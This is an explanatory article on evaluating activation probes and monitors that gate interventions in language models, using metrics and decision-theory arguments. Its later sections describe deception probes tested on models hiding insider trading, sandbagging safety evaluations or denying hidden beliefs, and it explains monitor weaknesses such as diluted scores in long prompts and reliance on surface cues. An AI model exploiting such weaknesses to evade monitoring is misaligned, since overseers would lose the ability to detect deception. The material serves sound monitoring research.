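# Evaluating probes and monitors of language model internals when they guide interventions

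## From an internal reading to an intervention

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model runs a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 numbers. Activations can contain information that does not appear in the finished text. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict one property from activations, such as whether an answer is likely to be wrong or whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack.

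A monitor combines a score that tracks a model in use with a rule for raising an alarm. In an activation monitor, the score comes from a probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the misuse probes now running in Google's Gemini. When an alarm triggers an action, the effect of that action matters as well as how well the probe classifies, because a correct alarm can trigger an action that achieves nothing and a false alarm can spoil a good answer.

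### Training and reading a probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained a deception probe using 306 true statements. They placed each statement once after an instruction telling the model that it is an honest assistant and once after an instruction telling it that it is a deceptive one. They cut the last five words off each statement, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely, and recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, at the remaining words. Because those words are identical in both versions, any systematic difference between the two sets of activations comes from the instruction.

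A linear probe condenses that difference into one formula:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two groups of examples as well as they can. The difference-of-means method subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. A logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as a probability.

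The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. Steering instead adds a vector in such a direction to the activations during generation, which changes the model's behaviour.

Probes are attractive largely because they require little extra computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

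### One request, from score to effect

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a system to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a user asks about a toxic industrial chemical, for example, a linear probe scores every token of the answer as the model writes it.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the system smooths them with a running average. In Kramár and colleagues' version, each new average is half the current token's score plus half the previous average. If the average is −2 and one token scores 4, the average rises to 1, then falls to −0.5 when the next token scores −2. Three tokens in a row scoring 4 would instead raise it from −2 to 1, then 2.5, then 3.25. With a threshold of 2, only the sustained run triggers the alarm.

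The labels for training such a probe describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to score an answer that is still in progress. A harmless answer and a harmful one can share the same harmless opening, and ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues weight the training loss towards the tokens with the highest scores, so a low score on a harmless opening adds almost nothing to the loss even if the answer later turns harmful. The same weighting heavily penalises a confidently high score anywhere in a harmless answer, which makes sense when a single flag cuts off everything that follows.

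Kramár and colleagues score prompts rather than answers, and their error rates depend heavily on how they combine the many token scores into one. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks they had hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless text lowered the average. Taking the highest value of the running average instead cut the misses to 1.7%, but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. They had set the threshold for each method on separate, short prompts.

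The next step is the gate, the rule that turns the score into a decision about whether to intervene. In the Anthropic system, a probe score above the threshold sends the exchange to a second, larger classifier. The system then refuses if the weighted sum of the two scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, is too high. Cunningham and colleagues tested this in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where the system scored live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

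The last link is the refusal's effect on the outcome. A refusal may keep a dangerous recipe from someone who would have used it, or it may deny a chemistry student an answer. The 0.05% includes both kinds of refusal, and a shadow run cannot show what either person would have done next.

### What a false alarm costs

Escalating unnecessarily to a more computationally intensive check is the least harmful mistake, because it only adds some computation, which the user doesn't notice. The first stage in the Anthropic system can therefore flag 110 times as much traffic as the whole system refuses. Kramár and colleagues reduce computation further by using two thresholds. The probe clears everything below the lower one, flags everything above the upper one, and passes only the uncertain cases between them to a language model.

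McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between kinds of action in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes look for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, and the best one caught 43% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers consider this performance too weak for a monitor whose false alarms reach users directly. They consider the probes usable as a first filter even at false-alarm rates of 20 to 40%, because a false alarm there only uses extra computation.

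Steering costs quality. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write gated steering as

h ← h + α·g(h)·v

where v is the steering vector, α its strength and g(h) the gate, a number from 0 to 1. One existing method, CAST, uses a hard gate that is either open or shut. Another, DSAS, lets a probe's output scale the push. On Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, DSAS cut the share of toxic continuations from 6.52% to 3.52%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the average probability that the model assigned to the right option slipped from 0.586 to 0.573, although fluency did not suffer. Exam questions give a toxicity filter nothing to correct, so that loss is in effect the price of steering where nothing was wrong.

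Text becomes much less coherent as steering gets stronger. When Bajwa and Poesio steered towards sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) along a difference-of-means direction, a judge model rated coherence at 9.67 out of 10 at half strength, 2.88 at full strength and 1.00 at double strength. Nobody had checked the judge against human raters, but a fall this large is hard to explain by a flaw in the judge.

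A retry requires a second generation, adds some delay, and may replace a good first answer with a worse one. Warning the model carries a similar risk. *The cognitive companion* (2026) describes a monitor for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. The monitor can insert guidance into the agent's context, alert a human operator, or reframe the task automatically. An unnecessary alert takes up the operator's attention, and unnecessary guidance may divert a run from an approach that would have succeeded.

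Blocking puts the whole burden on the user. Anthropic states on its help pages for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 that it sends some higher-risk requests to a less capable model and blocks others outright, and that it is still tuning its classifiers to reduce false positives. Such classifiers may read text, activations or both. Users of Claude Fable 5 can turn off the automatic switch to a weaker model. A block then pauses the conversation until they edit the message and retry, or send it to a weaker model themselves.

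Users can at least see these harms. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its system card described safeguards that users would not see. In the passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), these safeguards would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models, through methods such as prompt modification or steering vectors. A user whose request was flagged by mistake would have got a worse answer with no cue to rephrase or complain. After protests, Anthropic apologised, told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible, and warned that users might meet more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly. Flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model, according to the revised system card.

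### The standard metrics on one table

This example uses a probe for seriously wrong answers that, for simplicity, outputs only three different scores. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 answers.

| Probe score | Wrong answers | Sound answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 80 | 198 | 28.8% |
| 0.60 | 15 | 990 | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 8,712 | 0.06% |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% |

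The base rate is how often the monitored event occurs in the population where the monitor is used, here 1%. With the threshold at 0.9, only a score of 0.98 raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that raise an alarm, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that raise an alarm, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. These two rates form the operating point. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gives another operating point, with 95% detection and 12% false alarms. Which is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

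Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. At the higher threshold it is 80 out of 278, or about 29%, even though the monitor flags only 2% of sound answers. Precision is low because wrong answers are much rarer than sound ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, the same threshold would give a precision of 98%.

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the monitor classifies correctly, which here is (80 + 9,702) out of 10,000, or 97.8%. A monitor that never fires would classify all 9,900 sound answers correctly and miss all 100 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 99%. It would therefore have higher accuracy than the monitor that catches 80 of the 100 serious errors.

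AUROC avoids that problem because it doesn't use a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. A wrong answer at 0.98 outscores 98% of sound answers and ties with the other 2%, so its probability is 0.98 + 0.02/2, or 0.99. For wrong answers at 0.60 and 0.05, the probabilities are 0.93 and 0.44. Weighting these by how common each score is among wrong answers gives an AUROC of 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.44, or about 0.95. A monitor that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5, which is chance. Because AUROC uses no threshold, it doesn't describe any particular alarm rule. It also doesn't depend on the base rate, because it compares one wrong answer with one sound answer.

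Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The probe in the table is badly calibrated, because only 29% of the answers it scores at 0.98 are wrong. On a balanced test set, the same scores would look very well calibrated, because 98% of the answers scored at 0.98 would be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues report imperfect calibration even on evaluation sets balanced half and half.

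All of these figures also depend on who decides what counts as a true case. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 write a short safety assessment of each of its own conversations. This monitor works through text and uses no probe. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. The 78% therefore excludes any harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed.

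### Readable, right, helpful

A good AUROC on fresh examples is evidence that a state is readable, meaning that the activations contain something that correlates with the property. That something may not be the property itself. Bajwa and Poesio concede, for example, that their sycophancy probes may partly be measuring whether a reply echoes the user. How often an alarm is right also depends on the threshold and on the base rate where the monitor runs. Determining whether acting on the alarm helps requires comparing what happened after the intervention with what would have happened without it.

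In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a model was about to get a trivia question wrong. The probes worked modestly well in the four models with more than a billion parameters, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.73. But steering along the same direction, at six strengths, corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models tested. The models were small and the study steered at only one layer and token position, so a broader intervention might still work. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) suggests one possible reason for such failures: the direction that best detects a state may not be the one that steers it.

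A correct alarm also doesn't guarantee a useful action. If each of the 278 alarms in the table triggers a retry, and the retry fixes half of the 80 wrong answers, the service gains 40 correct answers. If the retry also spoils one in ten of the 198 correct answers it replaces, about 20 are lost, for a net gain of about 20. If it spoils three in ten, about 59 are lost, and users would be better off without the monitor. The table is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing runs with and without the retry.

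## What decision theory says about accuracy and loss

We can calculate the value of a gate by using one scale to measure both the harms an intervention prevents and the answers it spoils. This also shows when the usual metrics would lead us to choose the wrong probe.

### The net value of a gate

Take one conversation at random. It is heading for a harm with probability π, the base rate. If so, the monitor raises an alarm with probability t, the detection rate, and the intervention then averts the harm with probability r, the repair probability. Each averted harm saves L. If the conversation is harmless, the monitor raises a false alarm with probability f, and the intervention then spoils the answer with probability d, at a cost of c. The average gain per conversation is therefore

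net value = π·t·r·L − (1 − π)·f·d·c

Leaving the model alone has a net value of zero, so a gate with a positive value is better than no gate. A gate's decision loss is how far its value falls below that of the best available policy. We can estimate t and f from labelled test examples, but estimating r and d requires running the intervention. L and c are judgements about how bad each outcome is. Only their ratio affects which gate is best, which helps because few people could put an absolute number on either.

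Every term in the formula is a change from what would have happened without the intervention. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows the errors that arise without a fixed baseline like this. His example is the cost table that comes with a public dataset of German loan applicants. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. But the 5 is money the bank loses, while the 1 is profit it never made. Suppose the bank approves one good and one bad applicant and rejects one of each. It earns 1 and loses 5, so it loses 4 overall. If it instead makes four good loans, it gains 4. The difference between these outcomes is 8, but the cost table puts it at 6.

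The equivalent mistake with a monitor is to assign zero loss to every detected harm. If steering works 80% of the time, a detected harm still results in an average loss of 0.2L.

### The threshold that follows from the costs

The same reasoning works for a single conversation. Suppose a calibrated probe puts the probability of harm at q. Intervening gains q·r·L on average and loses (1 − q)·d·c, so it pays when

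q·r·L > (1 − q)·d·c

Collecting the terms in q gives the threshold:

q > dc / (rL + dc)

Suppose steering repairs 80% of harms and spoils 10% of harmless answers, and a harm is as bad as 100 spoiled answers. It is then right to steer whenever the probability of harm is above 0.1/(80 + 0.1), or about 0.12%, even though many conversations above that threshold are almost certainly harmless. If steering repaired only 8% of harms, the threshold would be about 1.2%. A threshold of 50% maximises accuracy, but it is right only when the expected benefit of steering a harmful conversation (rL) equals the expected damage from steering a harmless one (dc).

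This argument is much older than language models. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) derives an equivalent threshold for medical treatment and traces the measure of benefit behind it to the nineteenth-century philosopher Peirce. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) takes its loss model from a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings. Elkan's version for machine learning allows a loss for every combination of prediction and truth, so it covers interventions that sometimes fail.

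A more effective treatment justifies acting on weaker evidence. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth prescribing to patients whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. Their drug can harm any patient, whereas the formula above counts spoiled answers only in harmless conversations. This difference matters little when nearly all conversations are harmless.

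Using one threshold for every case also assumes that all harms are equally bad. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. By the same kind of inequality, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $5,000 payment when it is above 2.3%. A misuse monitor could likewise have a lower threshold for questions about nerve agents than for questions about picking locks.

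All these thresholds need probabilities that are calibrated for the traffic the monitor runs on. Elkan proves a formula that can correct the probabilities of a probe trained on balanced data. It assumes that only the base rate has changed, not the mix of examples within each class. The formula multiplies the probe's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides them by the old ones. For example, a probability of 97.6% on balanced data means odds of about 40 to 1. Where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the odds become 40 to 9,999, a probability of 0.4%, which is still above the 0.12% threshold. Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of data, because 10,000 conversations with a true risk of 0.1% contain only about ten harmful ones.

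### Two break-even conditions

Before turning on a gate, a developer can check whether it will do more good than harm. One way is to compare whole systems. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare an agent running alone with the same agent running under a critic, a second language model that reads its steps as text and intervenes when it predicts failure. The agent alone fails on a share p of tasks. The recovery rate R is the share of those failures that become successes under the critic, and the disruption rate D is the share of successes that become failures. The success rate therefore changes by

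p·R − (1 − p)·D

This is positive when p > D/(R + D). Vasudev and colleagues write the condition as p > d/(r + d), but R and D are capitalized here because their rates cover all failures and successes, including those where the critic never intervened. In one pilot they estimated R at about 12% and D at about 56%, so the critic could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time.

The other way is to look at the effect of each alarm. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, inserts a tag with a low confidence figure into a model's written reasoning. The paper calls this steering, although it doesn't alter activations. If a share P of alarms is correct, and the tag raises the chance of success by r after a correct alarm and lowers it by d after a false one, the average gain per alarm is

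P·r − (1 − P)·d

So the gate needs a precision above d/(r + d). In Theron's measurements, this minimum ranges from 20.5% to 81.4%, depending on the model and the prompt.

Both conditions weight a recovered failure and a spoiled success equally. If their importance differs, the minimum precision becomes dc/(rL + dc), the same as the threshold for a single conversation, and the minimum failure rate becomes Dc/(RL + Dc).

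The two conditions have the same form, so it's easy to put the wrong rates into them. If the monitor leaves unflagged cases unchanged, R equals t·r and D equals f·d. In the earlier retry example, with one in ten sound answers spoiled, r is 50% and d is 10% per alarm, so the minimum precision is 16.7%. The actual precision is 29%, so the retry helps. With 80% detection and 2% false alarms, R is 40% and D is 0.2% for the whole system, so the minimum failure rate is 0.5%. The actual rate is 1%, so the retry meets this condition too. Someone who put the per-alarm rates into the whole-system condition would conclude that the model had to fail 16.7% of the time, and would reject a useful gate.

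### Two probes and a million conversations

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Probe A detects 95% of the harmful ones, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Probe B detects 60%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. If each probe's curve consists of two straight segments that meet at its operating point, the AUROC is 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B. Suppose also that steering repairs 80% of detected harms and spoils 10% of falsely flagged answers.

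Steering repairs 76 harms and spoils about 5,000 answers with A, compared with 48 harms repaired and about 100 answers spoiled with B. The table gives the net value of each policy, measured in spoiled answers. It includes steering every conversation because Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing any prediction model with both treating everyone and treating no one.

| Cost of one harm, in spoiled answers | Probe A | Probe B | Steer everything |
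|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,600 | 4,700 | −92,000 |
| 175 | 8,300 | 8,300 | −86,000 |
| 1,000 | 71,000 | 47,900 | −20,000 |
| 30,000 | 2,275,000 | 1,439,900 | 2,300,000 |

If one harm is as bad as 100 spoiled answers, B is better despite its much lower AUROC. Choosing A over B prevents 28 more harms but spoils about 4,900 more answers, so A is better only if one harm is worse than about 175 spoiled answers. If one harm is worse than about 23,700 spoiled answers, steering every conversation is better than using either probe, because the 5% of harms that A misses outweigh the extra answers that steering every conversation would spoil.

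At a cost of 100, the break-even test requires a precision of at least 0.12%, and both probes would pass, A with 0.19% and B with 5.7%. But A raises about 49,000 more alarms than B and catches only 35 more harmful conversations, which is 0.07% of the extra alarms and below the minimum. A gate can therefore be worth having and still trigger many interventions that add more loss than they prevent.

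The ranking also depends on what steering can repair. If it repairs only 40% of the cases that A detects, A prevents 38 harms and B still prevents 48. B is then also better when one harm is as bad as 1,000 spoiled answers, by 47,900 to 33,000. It is better however bad a harm is, because it prevents more harms and spoils fewer answers. Steering could repair a smaller share of A's cases if those that are hard to detect are also hard to fix. Suppose A detects the same 60 harms as B plus 35 well-disguised ones that steering can't repair. Both probes then prevent 48 harms, but A spoils 4,900 more answers.

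### When AUROC is enough

AUROC ranks two probes correctly if one probe's ROC curve is nowhere below the other's and the effect of intervening doesn't vary with the score within either class. The probe with the higher curve can then match the false-alarm rate of any threshold on the other probe, with at least as high a detection rate. Because r and d don't depend on which cases a probe flags, the extra detections can only add value. The probe with the higher curve is therefore at least as good whatever the base rate and losses.

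The AUROC figure alone doesn't reveal whether two curves cross. The curves of A and B do, since B detects more at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and A detects more at 5%. Which part of a curve matters then depends on the costs. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that the best operating point is where the slope of the ROC curve equals the odds against the condition multiplied by the odds at the treatment threshold. For a gate, this is

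slope = [(1 − π)/π] · [dc/(rL)]

In the example, the slope is 12.5 when a harm is as bad as 100 spoiled answers and 1.25 when it is as bad as 1,000. Moving from B to A raises the detection rate by 7.1 percentage points for each additional point of false alarms, so the move is worthwhile only in the second case.

A common shortcut is to choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This is equivalent to using a slope of 1 regardless of how harmful misses and false alarms are. Rousson and Zumbrunn applied it to data from 4,658 people in the Framingham Heart Study, where it selected a threshold of 0.306. If a doctor's weighing of misses against false alarms implied a noticeably different threshold, using 0.306 soon became worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

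The probe with the higher ROC curve can still perform badly if its probabilities are wrong. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's predictions by ten. The AUROC wouldn't change, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and turn down a biopsy.

### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

A harm probe ranks conversations by risk, but the best conversations to intervene in are those where intervening improves the outcome most. If r, d, L and c are the same for every conversation, a higher risk always means a higher benefit, so ranking by risk and ranking by benefit give the same order. The two rankings can differ if any of these quantities varies.

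Suppose 20% of the requests from a group of determined attackers are harmful, but steering averts only 5% of the harms because the attackers try again. In another group, 5% of requests are harmful and steering averts 60% of the harms. If one harm is as bad as 100 spoiled answers, and steering spoils 10% of the answers to harmless requests, the net benefit of each intervention is equivalent to preventing about 0.9 spoiled answers in the group of attackers and 2.9 in the other. The less risky group should therefore have priority. Where steering corrects nothing, as in Roy and colleagues' trivia experiments, no ranking of the alarms can make it useful.

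*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) describes a reanalysis of SPRINT, a large randomised trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. Treatment reduced cardiovascular risk by an estimated 1.65 percentage points among people with a systolic pressure of at least 130, the usual high-risk group, and by 9.36 points among people whom a machine-learning model expected to benefit. Some difference is expected because the model selected people by their predicted effect. The figures also come from a trial that had already finished, so using the model to assign treatment might achieve less.

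An evaluator needs treatment effects as well as labels to score a ranking of cases by how much they would benefit from treatment. The method in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) compares the average treatment effect in the highest-ranked fraction of cases with the average in the whole population. It repeats this for larger and larger fractions and takes a weighted average of the differences. Like AUROC, the result depends on the order of the scores but not their size. A ranking that identifies harmful conversations perfectly would still score zero if steering helped all conversations equally. For language models, an evaluator can estimate the effect of intervening on a single alarm by running the same saved state with and without the intervention.

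### Which decision each metric represents

Flores and colleagues show that many standard metrics are averages of regret, which they define as the cost of a classifier's decisions compared with perfect prediction. The metrics differ in which cost ratios they include and how much weight they give to each.

Cost-weighted error is for a decision where the costs are known. It charges rL for each missed harm and dc for each false alarm, and accuracy is the special case where the two are equal. Medical researchers usually report an equivalent quantity called net benefit:

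net benefit = π·t − (1 − π)·f·(odds at the threshold)

The odds at the threshold are dc/(rL), so this is the net-value formula divided by rL, which expresses value in correct alarms. In the million conversations, if one harm is as bad as 100 spoiled answers, B is worth as much as 59 correct alarms with no false ones, and A is worth about 33. Vickers and colleagues advise researchers to agree on a plausible range of thresholds before comparing models. Choosing the range where a favoured model does best would bias the comparison.

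Proper scoring rules are useful for choosing a probe before we know how harmful each kind of error will be. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, equals the average regret when every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Flores and colleagues credit this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues. Log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 than the Brier score does. Flores and colleagues also had a language model review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. By its count, fewer than 15% of the papers with binary classifiers used proper scoring rules, while more than half of such papers at two of the conferences used accuracy.

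For a monitor of rare harms, though, the ordinary Brier score averages over the wrong thresholds. In the example, harm costs between 100 and 1,000 correspond to thresholds between 0.12% and 0.012%, which is about a thousandth of the full range. Flores and colleagues propose averaging regret only over plausible thresholds. They tested this on breast cancer predictions, where guidelines recommend preventive treatment above a risk threshold between 1.66% and 3%. A model tuned for a 2% threshold had the worst overall Brier score of the four they compared (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the lowest regret within the plausible range. Although this is only one dataset, it shows that the choice of range can reverse a ranking.

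AUROC is suitable when reviewers can examine only the highest-scoring cases and nobody yet knows how many they will have time for. In other settings, as Hand pointed out in 2009, it weights thresholds by how often the model's scores fall there, so the distribution of those scores in effect determines how much each kind of error counts.

Partial AUROC measures only the area under the ROC curve below a chosen false-alarm rate. It comes closest to matching the decision of which probe to choose when the false-alarm limit is uncertain but will not exceed some maximum. Flores and colleagues think such measures still lack a clear interpretation in decision theory. For false-alarm rates up to 1%, the average detection rate in the example is 57% for B and 9.5% for A. Partial AUROC therefore ranks B higher no matter how bad a harm is. That ranking is right if one harm is as bad as 100 spoiled answers,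 but wrong if it is as bad as 1,000.

Decision calibration is useful when a developer wants to predict a gate's expected loss from the probe's forecasts alone. For a gate with one threshold, decision calibration requires the average forecast to match the share of conversations that turn out harmful, both among flagged conversations and among unflagged ones. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) draws on a proof by Zhao and colleagues that calibrated forecasts let a user estimate the expected loss of a decision rule as accurately as if the true probabilities were known. Weaker forms of calibration give weaker guarantees. These guarantees cover only the forecasts of harm, not r and d.

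These metrics all average over every case, which can hide who bears the losses. Worst-group loss is the highest average loss among groups chosen in advance. It suits an operator who has to protect every group to some minimum standard, or who doesn't know which group will dominate future traffic. If B detected 65% of harms in English and 15% in other languages, and English accounted for 90% of the harms, its overall detection rate would still be 60%, but worst-group loss would reflect the 15%.

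Tail averages, also called conditional value at risk, measure the average loss over the worst share of outcomes. They suit an operator who cares far more about a few disasters than about many small failures. If one harm counts as much as 100 spoiled answers, B has the lower total loss across the million conversations, about 5,300 against 7,400 for A. The worst 0.01% is 100 conversations. With A, these include the 24 remaining harms and 76 spoiled answers, so the average loss is about 25. With B, they include 52 harms and 48 spoiled answers, and the average is about 52. A therefore looks twice as good on this measure, but the measure leaves out more than 4,900 of the answers A spoils.

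## Scoring probes on held-out examples

Most studies of probes only check how well the scores match the labels. Researchers collect labelled examples, train a probe on some of them and score the rest, and a high score doesn't trigger any intervention. Researchers can easily compare many probes this way because they can reuse the same labelled examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), for example, compared 2,000 probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*.

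### The strategic-deception probes

Several groups have rebuilt the probes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Goldowsky-Dill's team trained a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B using truncated true statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, a recipe Bajwa and Poesio later reused. The team then tested the probe on situations very unlike its training data, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 for the probe on such datasets.

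Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a threshold set to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?*, they found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. The detection rate fell to 73.2% when they corrected it. A mistake of this kind doesn't affect AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

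The same recipe did much worse on a smaller model and a wider range of lies. On Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. Scores ranged from 0.374, on prompts that press the model to contradict facts it knows, to 0.984, on a game where the prompt tells the model to lie. But when they trained probes on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the other 20%, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. "Held-out" examples can therefore come from the datasets a probe was trained on or from new ones, and a high score on the first kind is little evidence of how the probe will do on a kind of lie it hasn't seen.

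In one of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The probe flags the model's truthful answer as deceptive, possibly because telling the truth goes against the role. A gate that blocked or steered the model in response to this flag would suppress an honest answer.

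The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC among the 2,000 probes, while the choice of training facts accounted for 2.5%. Picking the best of 16 deception-specific wordings for each dataset raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. The higher figure is inflated because the researchers picked each wording on the same examples they used to score it. When they picked the best wording on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with about 6% by chance.

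The labels are uncertain too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that calling an answer strategically deceptive is a claim about what the model believes and wants. A model playing a liar may only be following instructions, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so its false statement is sincere. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to mislead anyone.

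Cooney and colleagues tried to get more reliable labels by training 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and then deny it. One of them reasons that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. For detectors based on activations or output probabilities, the median was between 0.81 and 0.85 when prompts told the original models to lie, and between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning reveals the belief.

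### The case for AUROC

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks harmful conversations above harmless ones, the property that is hardest to fix later. A developer can move a bad threshold or recalibrate inaccurate probabilities on a labelled sample, but neither change fixes a poor ranking.

A ranking is also enough for a review team that always reads a fixed share of traffic. If a model update raises every score by the same amount, a team that reads the top 1% still reads the same conversations, whereas a fixed threshold would flag many more.

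Different kinds of probe are hard to compare without a measure like AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio note that logistic regression scores are centred on zero and raw difference-of-means scores are not, so no single threshold works for both. Small test sets are another reason to use AUROC. One of their deception sets has 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. One false alarm among the 27 honest answers is a rate of 3.7%, so the set can't measure a false-alarm rate of 1%. AUROC uses all 729 pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer, although pairs that share an answer aren't independent.

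Accuracy at a fixed threshold can also hide a useful signal completely. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Other researchers had reported that such oracles were close to chance at tasks such as detecting sycophancy. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) also reports an accuracy of 0.50 on a sycophancy task, but an AUROC of 0.83. The oracle tended to answer "No" whatever the activations contained, but it usually favored "No" over "Yes" less strongly in the sycophantic cases.

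For example, suppose the oracle's score for "No" exceeds its score for "Yes" by 3 in every honest case and by 1 in every sycophantic case. It would always answer "No", so its accuracy on a balanced test would be 50%. But its AUROC would be 1, and it would be right every time if it answered "Yes" whenever the gap was below 2. Bauer and colleagues also found that AUROC was much less sensitive than accuracy to the phrasing of the question, and they recommend AUROC as the default for yes-or-no tasks.

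These are strong reasons to use AUROC for choosing among probes during development, but they all hold only if the positive and negative examples differ in the property that will matter when the gate acts.

### Cues in the surrounding text

A probe can reach a high AUROC by detecting the wording that sets up a behaviour. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,916 short answers from three models. Each model answered a factual question once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Every false answer follows a persona instruction and every true one follows the assistant instruction, so the instruction at the start of the conversation perfectly predicts the label.

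The researchers then removed this cue by placing both answers after the persona instruction. They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule. For example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rate "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes.

| What the probe trained on | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the persona instruction | Correct answer breaks the format |
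|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
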